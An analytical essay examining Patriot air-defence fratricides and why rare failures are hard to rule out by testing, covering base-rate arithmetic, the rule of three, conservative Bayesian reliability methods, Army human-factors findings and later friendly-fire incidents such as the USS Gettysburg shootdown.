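The rate per flight is the average risk that Patriot added to a mission, although a pilot who passed several batteries faced more risk than one who passed none. The rate per engagement is useful for judging whether a battery that has just fired was firing at an enemy. With only eleven engagements, that rate is very uncertain, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent.

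A low rate of shootdowns per flight can still be a poor record. In the air command's initial count, enemy fire brought down six coalition helicopters and one jet, an A-10. Patriot shot down two jets, so by that count it was more dangerous to coalition jets than the Iraqi forces were. But Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives. Weighing those lives against the losses depends on how many people the nine missiles would have killed, which neither denominator measures.

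### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Board also cited a "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio", which compares the 41,000 flights with the nine ballistic missiles Patriot engaged. It used the ratio to show how badly a largely automatic procedure suited Iraq. The reason is a base-rate problem. When real threats are very rare, a large share of alarms will be false even if the alarm system is accurate.

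Suppose the computer correctly labels every real missile but also labels one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 flights, crews would see missile symbols for about four friendly aircraft and the nine real missiles, so about three in ten symbols would be wrong. If the error rate were one in 1,000, the computer would label 41 friendly aircraft as missiles, and more than four in five symbols would be wrong.

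If M missiles and F friendly flights are in the air and the computer mislabels a fraction f of the flights as missiles, the share of missile symbols that are real is M ÷ (M + Ff). This share depends on the numbers of missiles and friendly flights as well as the computer's error rate. With 1,000 missiles, 1,000 friendly flights and an error rate of one in 10,000, there would be on average one false missile symbol in every ten such wars, so a crew could trust the symbol almost completely. Designers who expected a massed attack could reasonably have trained crews to do so, but that training was dangerous in Iraq.

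The same arithmetic shows why a high accuracy figure is not very reassuring. Defense One (2015) mentioned the Patriot shootdowns while warning that autonomous weapons could work perfectly 99.99 per cent of the time and still fail badly. The public summary does not contain that figure. If the figure refers to friendly flights, it matches the error rate of one in 10,000 used above, which gave four friendly flights mistaken for missiles.

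A false label does not always lead to a launch, because a crew or commander may catch the error, as one battery reportedly did with the second F/A-18. There were therefore probably more than two false labels in Iraq, but no public source gives the number.

The base rate was even lower for anti-radiation missiles. The nine missiles the Board counted were all ballistic, and its summary mentions no Iraqi anti-radiation missiles. If Iraq launched none, every anti-radiation symbol on a Patriot screen was false, however good the computer was. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw this symbol. Including Iraq's other missiles brings the total to 23 among 41,000 flights, which is still fewer than one in 1,700.

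### Very poor identification and very rare failures

The Board remarked on very-low-probability failures in the same paragraph in which it complained that Mode 4 had performed very poorly. Both statements can be true because they can describe different events. Unanswered IFF queries may be common while shootdowns are rare, because an aircraft that doesn't reply must also look like a missile and come within reach of a battery that fires.

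If IFF had failed to reply on one flight in ten, for example, there would have been 4,100 such flights. The public accounts do not establish whether the F/A-18's IFF replied, but if both lost jets were among these flights, about one in 2,000 of them ended in a shootdown. That is ten times the average risk per flight, and the pilots facing it might not have known that their equipment had failed.

The two statements still suggest different responses. If the failures were very improbable, the shootdowns look like bad luck in a very large operation, while the complaint about Mode 4 points to a known fault that nobody had repaired. The evidence for the known fault is stronger, because the Board said it had seen Mode 4 perform poorly in many exercises but gave no data on how improbable the failures were. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot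 had also targeted friendly aircraft twice in a field evaluation in March 2000. An error that appears twice in one peacetime evaluation is unlikely to be a one-in-a-million event, although targeting is not the same as firing and evaluators may set up hard cases on purpose.

The public summary makes no explicit argument about operational testing, and the Board did not recommend a test of any particular size. Others have concluded from the Board's numbers that the failures were too rare for tests to find. The Board did not claim this, and the conclusion depends on a separate calculation of how many trials a test would need.

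## How much testing would it take to rule out a failure this rare?

To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs no more than once in a million trials, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. Statisticians call the calculation behind this number the rule of three.

### The rule of three

As with the pairings in Iraq, n independent trials that each fail with probability p all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run is weak evidence if a bad system could easily have produced it by luck, so testers look for the value of p at which luck would produce such a run only one time in twenty:

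(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If a system's failure probability p were above about 3/n, it would get through n trials without a failure less than 5 per cent of the time. So n clean trials support a p below about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. The 95 per cent is the minimum chance that the test would have caught a system with a higher p. It is not the probability that this system's p is below 3/n, which also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

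| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials needed | Chance that 1,000 trials reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 20,500 (the 2003 shootdown rate per flight) | 61,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 0.1% |

Drug companies use the rule, as regulators require, to calculate an upper limit for the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial suffered, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, adds that readers of any report of zero events should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. The same question applies to air defence, because if testers record only launches, the results won't show that a jet appeared on the screen as a missile for ten seconds and then appeared as an aircraft again.

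The 61,000 flights in the table are about one and a half times the number the coalition made in the whole air campaign. Repeating the campaign with the same number of flights, without Patriot shooting down any coalition aircraft, would not have ruled out the 2003 rate, because a system with exactly that rate would get through that many flights without a shootdown about 14 per cent of the time. A single shootdown during the test would raise the requirement from 61,000 flights to about 97,000.

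Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million pairings would not have been enough either, because the war involved 2.46 million pairings. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk of any shootdown in a war is below 5 per cent, testers would need to run about 58 times the war's exposure, or 2.4 million flights, without a failure. The multiple is 58 whether they count flights, pairings or radar updates, because the unit cancels out.

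### What ordinary tests are large enough to show

Testers normally set the size of a test by deciding what performance it must demonstrate and how often they can tolerate rejecting a good weapon or accepting a bad one. Demonstrating a hit rate takes a manageable number of shots. If a missile hits 14 targets out of 14, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it hits more than eight times in ten. To be as confident that it hits more than nine times in ten, they need 29 hits out of 29.

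Even these modest numbers are often out of reach. In *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies, warned that an operational test will always be short of time, realism and data, and is at best an adequate approximation of combat. *Summary of the National Research Council Report on “Reliability Growth”* (Fries, Cherry and colleagues, 2015) reports that a later Council panel found that pressure to deploy new capabilities often leads the Pentagon to field systems that have not demonstrated adequate reliability.

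The operational test office's entry for fiscal 2005, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, lists only five flight tests, two of which took place in November 2005, after the fiscal year had ended. The Army fired 12 interceptors at six targets, all stand-ins for ballistic missiles or similar threats, and stopped four of the targets. If the six engagements are comparable, that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 22 to 96 per cent. In one of the November tests, the battery launched an extra missile after a false indication that a launch had failed, a fault frequent enough for a handful of trials to catch.

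The entry mentions no friendly aircraft in any of the five tests. If there were none, the tests could not have revealed the failure that killed three men in 2003. If each test had included a friendly jet that the battery observed 200 times, there would have been 1,000 observations, and a fault that occurs once in a million observations would have had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing.

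### The published limits

Two papers from 1993 applied this arithmetic to software that lives depend on. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Aircraft control systems must be about this reliable.

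A system that reliable fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait over a million years to see one failure, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Butler and Finelli note that such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies. A sound estimate would also require more than one failure, so testing would take even longer.

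Testing would still take too long if engineers fixed each fault as it appeared and extrapolated from the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to published data from six programs. In the first, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. The quickest of the six programs would need 45,000 years.

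Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that progress slows down because faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the system less. In their data from a command-and-control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

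Their best-known result concerns a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing. An observer who starts with no opinion about its reliability should put the probability that it survives a further time t at

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50 per cent. By the same formula, being 95 per cent sure of a war without a shootdown would require clean testing equal to the exposure of 19 wars. This is less than the 58 wars above because it requires only an overall probability of 95 per cent, while the earlier calculation required 95 per cent confidence that the risk was below 5 per cent.

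Patriot's fratricide rate was high enough to measure, at least in principle. Butler and Finelli call testing infeasible only for failure rates below one in ten million per hour. If sixty batteries ran around the clock for the thirty days of the air campaign, they logged 43,200 hours and shot down two friendly jets, or one per 21,600 hours. Ruling out that rate would take about 65,000 battery-hours without a friendly shootdown. Sixty batteries could accumulate those hours in 45 days, but only in wartime, with some 1,400 flights a day passing overhead.

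### What prior evidence can add

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have inspected the design, verified parts of the software or seen similar systems in use. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results, but it normally requires a prior distribution, which states how likely each possible value of p is before testing. Nobody knows enough about a very rare failure to justify a prior that detailed, and when the tests produce no failures, the answer depends heavily on those details.

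Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't require the assessor to specify a full prior distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of it to self-driving cars. The assessor states only one main belief, that with confidence θ the failure probability is no higher than an ambitious design goal ε. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that belief. The method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic answer, so the assessor's conclusion holds whichever of them is right.

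After n clean trials, the pessimistic prior concentrates all the remaining doubt, 1 − θ, on a failure probability at the edge of the bound p that the assessor wants to establish. A system there is just bad enough to matter and is the bad system most likely to survive the test. The guaranteed confidence that the true value is within the bound is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues compared the method with a RAND Corporation study, which found that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that it was as safe as a human driver. By their method, an assessor who was already 90 per cent confident that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver would need only 69 million miles, while one who was 10 per cent confident of this would need 476 million.

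The same formula shows roughly how prior evidence could change the amount of testing a weapon needs. Suppose the aim is to rule out a failure rate of one in a million, and the design goal is one in 100 million. With 90 per cent prior confidence that the weapon meets the goal, about 750,000 observations without a failure would be enough. At 50 per cent the requirement rises to three million, almost exactly what the rule of three gives, and at 10 per cent it exceeds five million.

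Strong prior evidence therefore cuts the number of observations needed by a factor of four, which still leaves far more than any Patriot flight test could supply. The 90 per cent also needs a basis, and one possible basis is the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this. If a method has succeeded in all n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in eight attempts would justify 90 per cent, provided that someone had established that all eight systems really were that reliable. Patriot's record was evidence against such confidence, since crews had already targeted friendly aircraft twice in the field evaluation of March 2000.

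A commander might care less about a bound on p than about the chance of getting through the next war without a shootdown. Salako and Muhammad (2025) solved that version of the problem in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They stress that a prior can be pessimistic for one claim and optimistic for another, so assessors cannot reuse a "worst case" from a different question. With the invented figures above, 90 per cent confidence that p is at most one in 100 million, their solution guarantees an 88 per cent chance of no failure in the next 2.46 million exposures before any testing. Three million failure-free observations raise it to 95 per cent. An observer with no prior opinion would reach only 55 per cent after the same test. Most of the assurance therefore comes from the prior belief and would be unfounded if that belief were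 wrong.

In the newest work, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026), Salako and Muhammad studied how the amount of detail in operating records affects the assessment of software that sorts situations into two classes. Such software can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. Patriot's computer can make the same two kinds of error when it classifies a track, by labeling a jet as a missile or a missile as a jet.

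They found that whether the log records the type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs, but can matter a great deal after just one. In one of their examples, an assessor who knows the type needs about a thousand times as many further clean results to regain 95 per cent confidence as one whose log records only "a failure". Under slightly weaker starting beliefs, no finite number of clean results restores that confidence. Vague records therefore make a system look better than it is, even to someone trying to be cautious. The Patriot records may have been even less informative, if Riggs was right that none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

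### Trials on a range and exposure in a war

All these calculations assume that test trials resemble wartime exposures. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a system's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody had a sound method for using reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another.

A made-up case shows how much a mismatch between test and war conditions can weaken the evidence from a test. Suppose a battery can shoot down a friendly jet only while it has lost contact with its headquarters. Contact is lost in one observation in ten during the war, but in only one in a thousand on the test range, where engineers keep the links working. Three million clean test observations would then include only 3,000 made without contact. Those 3,000 would rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 under those conditions, and so only about one in 10,000 for the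 war as a whole. Ignoring the mismatch would make the test seem to rule out a rate of one in a million, which is a hundred times lower.

Tests may omit some wartime conditions entirely. If interference between closely spaced radars created a false missile in 2003, as Hawley believes, a lone battery on a range would not produce one however often it repeated the test. Tests are also short, so equipment has less time to drift out of adjustment and crews have less time to tire. A crew at a test range usually knows that a target is coming, and any missile symbol that appears is almost certainly correct, whereas in Iraq most such symbols may have been wrong.

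Long clean runs under easy conditions can also mislead because the rule of three treats trials as independent. Calm conditions tend to persist, so a system can pass thousands of trials in a row because they are all much alike. Salako and Muhammad modelled an assessor who allows for this possibility. The guaranteed confidence rises with each clean result at first, but eventually starts to fall, because a very long clean run suggests unvarying conditions more than a reliable system.

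Assessors can reuse some evidence from one setting in another if they have reason to think the new setting is no more dangerous. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions in the same city. With an assessor who is 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse, 1,000 failure-free winter trials replace only about 120 summer ones, and each additional winter trial adds less. A weapon that moves from a test range to a war faces more traffic, more confusion and poorer communications, so it would be hard to defend the assumption that the new setting is no more dangerous.

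### New software and old evidence

Software changes cause a similar loss. Programmers who fix one fault may introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the new version for a long time without trouble.

Zhao and colleagues calculate this for their car. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to establish the claim. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80 per cent, it needs 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. The increase is so large partly because the strong prior belief in the design goal applied to the old version, and for the new one the assessor has only the comparison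 to rely on.

Patriot's software changed repeatedly, including after the 2003 shootdowns, when the Army had little choice but to improve it. After each change, some of the earlier tests no longer count as evidence about the current system. One of the two failed tests of November 2005 was meant to demonstrate new software in the missile and on the ground, and all three interceptors missed. The operational test office's entry gives no cause because the Army was still analysing the data, so the new software may not have been responsible. Earlier intercepts with older software could not settle whether this version worked.

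### Testing the parts separately

If a failure is too rare to observe, testers can break it into steps that are common enough to measure. They can also save trials with importance sampling, in which they test dangerous cases more often than those cases occur in practice and then correct the estimate for the difference. The figures in the following decomposition are illustrative and do not come from Patriot data.

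Suppose a shootdown requires three things on the same flight:

- The aircraft does not reply to the IFF query: 1 in 20.
- Its flight path looks like a missile's: 1 in 1,000.
- Nobody outside the battery corrects the mistake: 1 in 50.

If the three steps are independent, they coincide once in 20 × 1,000 × 50 flights, or one in a million. Three million test flights would be barely enough to rule out a risk of that size, but testers could estimate it roughly with 9,000 trials of the separate steps. In 2,000 IFF queries, they would expect about 100 to get no reply. In 5,000 simulated flight paths, they would expect about five to resemble a missile's, enough to place the true rate between roughly 1 in 430 and 1 in 3,100. In 2,000 staged mistakes, they would expect about 40 to go uncorrected.

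The separate measurements are also useful for repairs. The Army would know from them that halving the rate of IFF failures halves the risk of a shootdown, and it could check that it had halved the failure rate within a few hundred queries.

Multiplying the three probabilities can understate the risk. If the battery has lost its data link, nobody outside can correct the mistake in time, so the third probability rises from 1 in 50 to 1. The overall risk then rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 20,000 flights. (This is close to the actual rate in 2003 only by coincidence, since the figures are invented.) Even if the link is down only a tenth of the time, the average risk is about six times the original estimate. Testers who measured all three steps only with working links would therefore get a dangerously low estimate, even if every measurement was correct.

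Two batteries of the same design made the same mistake about Nathan White's jet, and separate designs do not fail independently either. Littlewood and Strigini discuss having separate teams write programs for the same task, in the hope that the programs will not fail together. In experiments, such programs failed together more often than expected by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for every program.

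Butler and Finelli consider it impossible to prove by experiment that components of a very reliable system fail independently, because the proof would require observing the rare coincidences themselves. That is true of all three steps together, but testers can check whether two of the steps tend to fail together. In the example, an IFF failure and a lack of outside correction should coincide about five times in 5,000 staged mistakes if they are independent. If a missing link both prevented correction and caused every IFF failure, by leaving the battery without the right codes, they would coincide about 250 times. The difference would be obvious, as long as the test included batteries without a link. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no link, but a planner would have had to think of testing a battery in that condition.

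## Did testing miss the failures, or were they found and left unfixed?

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's computer could mistake aircraft for missiles. According to Hawley, software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and information about it never reached the crews' training. If he is right, the failures were not simply too rare for a test to show. But a test can reveal that the computer mislabels aircraft without revealing how often a wrong label leads to a launch. The evidence suggests that the Army had been told about the mislabelling but had never measured that rate.

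### What the tests had shown

The finding comes from work that began in 2004, when Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how Patriot units had reached the point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable. Hawley's team read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed people at the base and watched crews train. In 2006 an Army manager asked how 20 years of human-factors work on Patriot had missed the problems the team was describing. The team then reviewed the available assessments and test reports going back to the mid-1980s.

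Hawley gives no dates for the tests that showed misclassification and no counts of errors or friendly aircraft, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from his report. He is also not quite definite about what the crews knew, writing that users were not informed of the problem or, if they were, did little that was effective about it.

He had been warning about Patriot's automatic mode for over a decade, which gave him an interest in showing that the warnings were right. But much of the 2007 report is an admission of failure by his own profession, and the Army's own laboratory published it. Patriot's targeting of friendly aircraft in the March 2000 field evaluation and IFF's poor record in exercises also support his account.

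Some warnings came from outside testing. In his 2017 essay, Hawley mentions anecdotal reports from the 1991 Gulf War of close calls with friendly aircraft, which people blamed on classification and identification errors in the automatic mode. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper on what automation research meant for air defence, and he urged developers and trainers to be careful with that mode. They did not take his advice. After the 2003 war, a warrant officer who had helped investigate the shootdowns told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

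That praise goes further than Hawley's own claim. He writes that specialists in human error are very good at predicting the kinds of mistakes people will make but very weak at predicting when or how many. A reader of the 1992 paper could have expected that a crew would one day trust a wrong label, but could not have known whether two aircraft would be lost that way in a month or one in a decade.

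### How the Army lost the finding

Patriot's developers kept looking for technical fixes for misclassification, such as more artificial intelligence and ways to recognise an aircraft that does not answer an IFF query. According to Hawley, the working assumption in the meantime was that operators would compensate for the computer's known unreliability in classifying tracks, and nobody tested that assumption.

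Such a check would have needed far fewer trials than the millions required to rule out a one-in-a-million failure. Testers could have mixed some false missile symbols with real ones and counted how many the crews rejected. By the rule of three, if crews had faced 60 independent false symbols and fired at none, testers could have been 95 per cent confident that crews would fire at fewer than one in twenty. If crews had fired at most of them, the Army would have learned that they provided almost no safeguard. Crews also had very little time to compensate. According to the British inquiry, the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, while Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds.

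The gap arose partly because the Army classified soldiers' performance as a matter of "supportability" rather than system performance, so testers concentrated on hardware and software and assessed operators mostly with questionnaires. Hawley objects that operators who are new to a system "don't know what they don't know". Questionnaires are especially poor at detecting misplaced trust, because a crew that believes the computer is always right will report no problem with it.

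The Army had a programme, MANPRINT (Manpower and Personnel Integration), to make sure that soldiers could use the weapons it bought. It began in the mid-1980s, shortly after Patriot entered service, and its early Patriot assessments dealt with controls, displays and symbols. Later upgrades turned the crews from operators of a weapon into supervisors of a computer, but the assessments hardly changed. Problems with human performance began to appear in test results, and the usual response was to dismiss them as isolated training issues that the Army could fix later. Hawley reports that it never addressed most of them.

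The classification of a fault mattered because Army rules required a response to faults in equipment, including software, but not to faults in training. When a test revealed an equipment fault, the programme manager had to produce a "get well" plan as a condition of releasing the system, and the Army's independent evaluator monitored the plan's progress. When a test revealed a training fault, the evaluator could inform the commands responsible for training but judged that it had no authority to demand a plan from them, and they did not have to acknowledge the problem. If a crew fired at an aircraft that the computer had misidentified as a missile, reviewers could call it a software fault because the computer was wrong, or a training fault because the crew believed the computer. Hawley describes these rules as his team met them in 2006 and does not say when they began.

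His report also contains some evidence that the testers missed things. He writes that the human problems were starting to show up in test results, but that the assessments and test reports he reviewed never discussed inadequate training or the crews' weakening control over the computer. He concedes that, in that sense, the specialists missed both. These statements can both be true if testers recorded the problems as separate incidents and nobody identified the underlying cause. "Found and left unfixed" therefore describes the computer's misclassification better than it describes the crews' inability to catch it.

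Past success made the problem harder to see. Hawley writes that the Army reduced Patriot crews' training and experience after the Gulf War, and that people tend to stop checking an automated system when it runs for long periods without trouble. When a fault seldom causes harm, crews have mostly good experiences with the computer, so they are less ready when it is wrong.

### The 2006 test of the post-war software

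Post-Deployment Build 6 was the first major Patriot software revision after the war to undergo this scrutiny. Its developers wrote it to correct many of the deficiencies that had contributed to the shootdowns. The Army ran an operational test of it, called a limited user test, in 2006, and Hawley's team evaluated human performance.

The Army also used the test to try a new way of making firing decisions, adding a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion command post, similar to the combat information center on a Navy ship. If the idea worked, the center's larger team would take over the firing decision from the two people in each battery's control station. The Army first had to show that the center gave the team a picture of the airspace good enough for more accurate decisions, and that the team could decide fast enough to stop a ballistic missile.

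Problems with training for the test began in the autumn of 2005. The test unit completed its scheduled training events, but individuals and crews did not reach the required performance. Hawley's team found that the training put too little emphasis on fighting the air battle, the focus of the test, and that its standards and feedback to the crews were inadequate.

During the test, fratricides and the conditions that produce them were still "all-too-frequent". Those conditions included lost network connections and tracks that the system dropped or matched wrongly. The fratricides were presumably simulated, and Hawley gives no count of them or of the friendly aircraft involved.

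A report of more than one fratricide is informative even without an exact count. Suppose the test included 5,000 pairings of a friendly aircraft with a battery. If the chance of a fratricide were one in a million per pairing, the test would have had a 1 in 200 chance of producing at least one and about a 1 in 80,000 chance of producing two or more. Several fratricides would mean the failure was far more common than that, at least under the conditions of the test.

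The last qualification matters because testers often choose hard cases on purpose. Suppose a confusing situation arises on one wartime flight in 1,000, and a crew faced with it wrongly fires one time in 20. A shootdown would occur about once in 20,000 flights, roughly the rate of 2003. But a test that staged 100 such situations would produce about five fratricides, so the system could look dangerous within days on a range even if it could go weeks in a war without one.

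The poor training weakens the test as evidence about the new software. Hawley points out that when crews are badly prepared, nobody can tell whether a bad result comes from the system or the crew. Test planners also rewrote or restricted events to work around what the crews could not do. Hawley calls the outcome a "hollow test", a term from the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) for a test that meets the requirement to test but adds little knowledge.

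For fratricide, though, it may be right to measure crew and software together, since crews use the software in combat. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the new software required more operator training than the Army's standard provided. Ordinary units would therefore have had much the same trouble as the test unit. If the planners' changes made the test easier, the fratricides occurred despite that.

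The Army then moved to release the software conditionally, promising to fix the remaining problems later. According to Hawley, the request for release contained "the usual" assurances that all was well and mostly left out the human problems, which resembled those the Army's board had blamed for the 2003 shootdowns. He says his team came under "enormous pressure" to support the request. This is better evidence than his account of the older tests, because he was present and did not have to reconstruct events from documents. It shows how the Army treated an unwelcome result even after two shootdowns, but it does not prove that the Army treated earlier results the same way.

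The Army accepted that the computer could be wrong, added oversight to the chain of firing decisions, and began to train crews on incidents like those of 2003 and on how to question the computer's classification of a track. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that courses were not substantially longer, and that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software. They were most common when events departed from the script and crews faced a situation they had not practised. Tests that follow a script will therefore tend to underestimate the danger.

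### Ding's argument about software development

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that the cause of military software accidents arises well before any operational test, in the order in which contractors develop the software. In the "waterfall" sequence, which Hawley also criticises, users see the software late. Ding expects this to result in confusing displays and controls, and to leave developers unaware of dangers that users would have pointed out. When tests do reveal a danger, he expects reworking the design to be too slow and expensive.

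In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The cause was a timing error that made the computer less precise the longer it ran. Ding reports that technical specialists had already found the error and written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

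Ding treats the 2003 Tornado shootdown as a known problem left unfixed, but concedes, at least in part, that testing missed the problem behind the F/A-18 shootdown. For the Tornado, he quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who writes that operational testing had identified the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that the Army had neither corrected it nor taught crews about it. Scharre wrote the preface to Hawley's 2017 essay, so his account may not be independent of Hawley's. For the F/A-18, Ding accepts that false tracks from radars working close together were relatively unpredictable and would have been difficult to uncover during development.

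He cites separate evidence from the General Accounting Office, which found at an earlier stage of Patriot's development that the Army had gone ahead with production even though tests had identified major problems.

Another of Ding's cases involves Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Three weeks later the General Accounting Office published a report on weapons testing, based on interviews it had finished in March. It had found that crews on the Aegis test ranges could work out roughly when a threat would come, from which direction and of what type. The interviews, which hindsight could not have influenced, show that auditors had noticed a weakness in the tests before the accident, but they don't establish that a better test would have prevented it.

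Ding's general claim, that waterfall development raises the risk of accidents, is harder to establish. He compares three accidents with one success, the software that the US Air Force used to schedule flights out of Kabul in 2021, and all four cases are American. He would also need to examine waterfall-built systems that had no accidents. He acknowledges that the accidents had several overlapping causes and that early contact with users cannot reveal every danger. His remedy, frequent revision with constant feedback, also makes rare failures harder to rule out, because some of the earlier test evidence becomes obsolete with each new version.

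Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because they had so little time and information. Hawley also doubts that people can reliably supervise such a machine, but he still considers expertise essential to using it safely. Unnamed soldiers said that one battery examined the second F/A-18's flight data and held its fire. If they were right, this supports Hawley's view of expertise.

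Raytheon claimed in 2005 that Patriot had performed as designed. That claim is compatible with Ding's argument, because he considers software to have failed when it does not meet its users' needs, even if it satisfies every technical requirement in the contract.

### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also uses Aegis, shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea. The jet was approaching the carrier Harry S. Truman to land. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that those aboard the cruiser had identified it as an anti-ship cruise missile of the kind the Houthi movement in Yemen was firing at American ships. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Gettysburg then fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), citing the Navy's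 investigation, reports that the ship targeted a third jet but did not fire.

People aboard had known for some time that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment was unreliable. Several told investigators that it often failed by displaying old information, not showing Mode 5, or not matching its data with the network that combines tracks from different sensors. Link 16, the data link between ships and aircraft, had also deteriorated in the preceding weeks, and on the evening before the shootdown it was down for about three hours. Air Force Times reported that the carrier strike group, the formation the cruiser was helping to defend, had left the IFF failures essentially unaddressed.

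Those on watch that night did not know that IFF was not working, TWZ reported, and the investigators wrote of a "false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly. The Tornado's crew also assumed their IFF was working, but they had no warning of the fault, whereas others aboard the Gettysburg had repeatedly seen the fault in the ship's IFF.

The ship had also had little practice with the rest of the group, having operated with them on only seven of the previous 45 days. It took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. One strike group official told investigators he would have liked the ships to sail together for more than two days, so they could find out what did not work and try something else. That night, observers aboard the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the engagements so its helicopter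 could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having radar problems.

A Navy officer told reporters that the problem with IFF interoperability was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". He said the Navy had "discovered" this, but did not make clear whether that was before or after the shootdown. The crew had reported failing equipment before the shootdown, but the Navy may not yet have known that the failures had a common cause in software across the fleet.

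U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary, attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. This omission resembles the habit Hawley described of treating a failure with both technical and human causes as a training problem. However, officials said the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident and had started 15 training initiatives.

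The investigators held the captain responsible. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quotes their finding that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented the incident. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. An Army board had also recommended a reprimand for the Patriot battalion's tactical director in the 2003 F/A-18 case. It reasoned that he could have stopped the missile after launch, which Hawley considered hindsight.

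Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off the Gettysburg investigation, wrote that as fleet commander he had failed to assess the "total risk accumulated" in the strike group from its equipment and its proficiency. By his account, nobody had properly assessed how these weaknesses combined. Each may have looked tolerable alone, but together they left the ship with a poor chance of recognising its own aircraft.

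The comparison with Patriot is limited because the investigation was about a ship's readiness and gives no evidence of what operational tests of Aegis had shown. A missile warning was also more believable in the Red Sea than in Iraq, because Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during the US campaign against Iran. Ryan, in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*, quotes US Central Command's statement that the defenders shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Central Command said the cause was under investigation. In September Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported that data from the Congressional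 Research Service also listed all three as friendly-fire losses.

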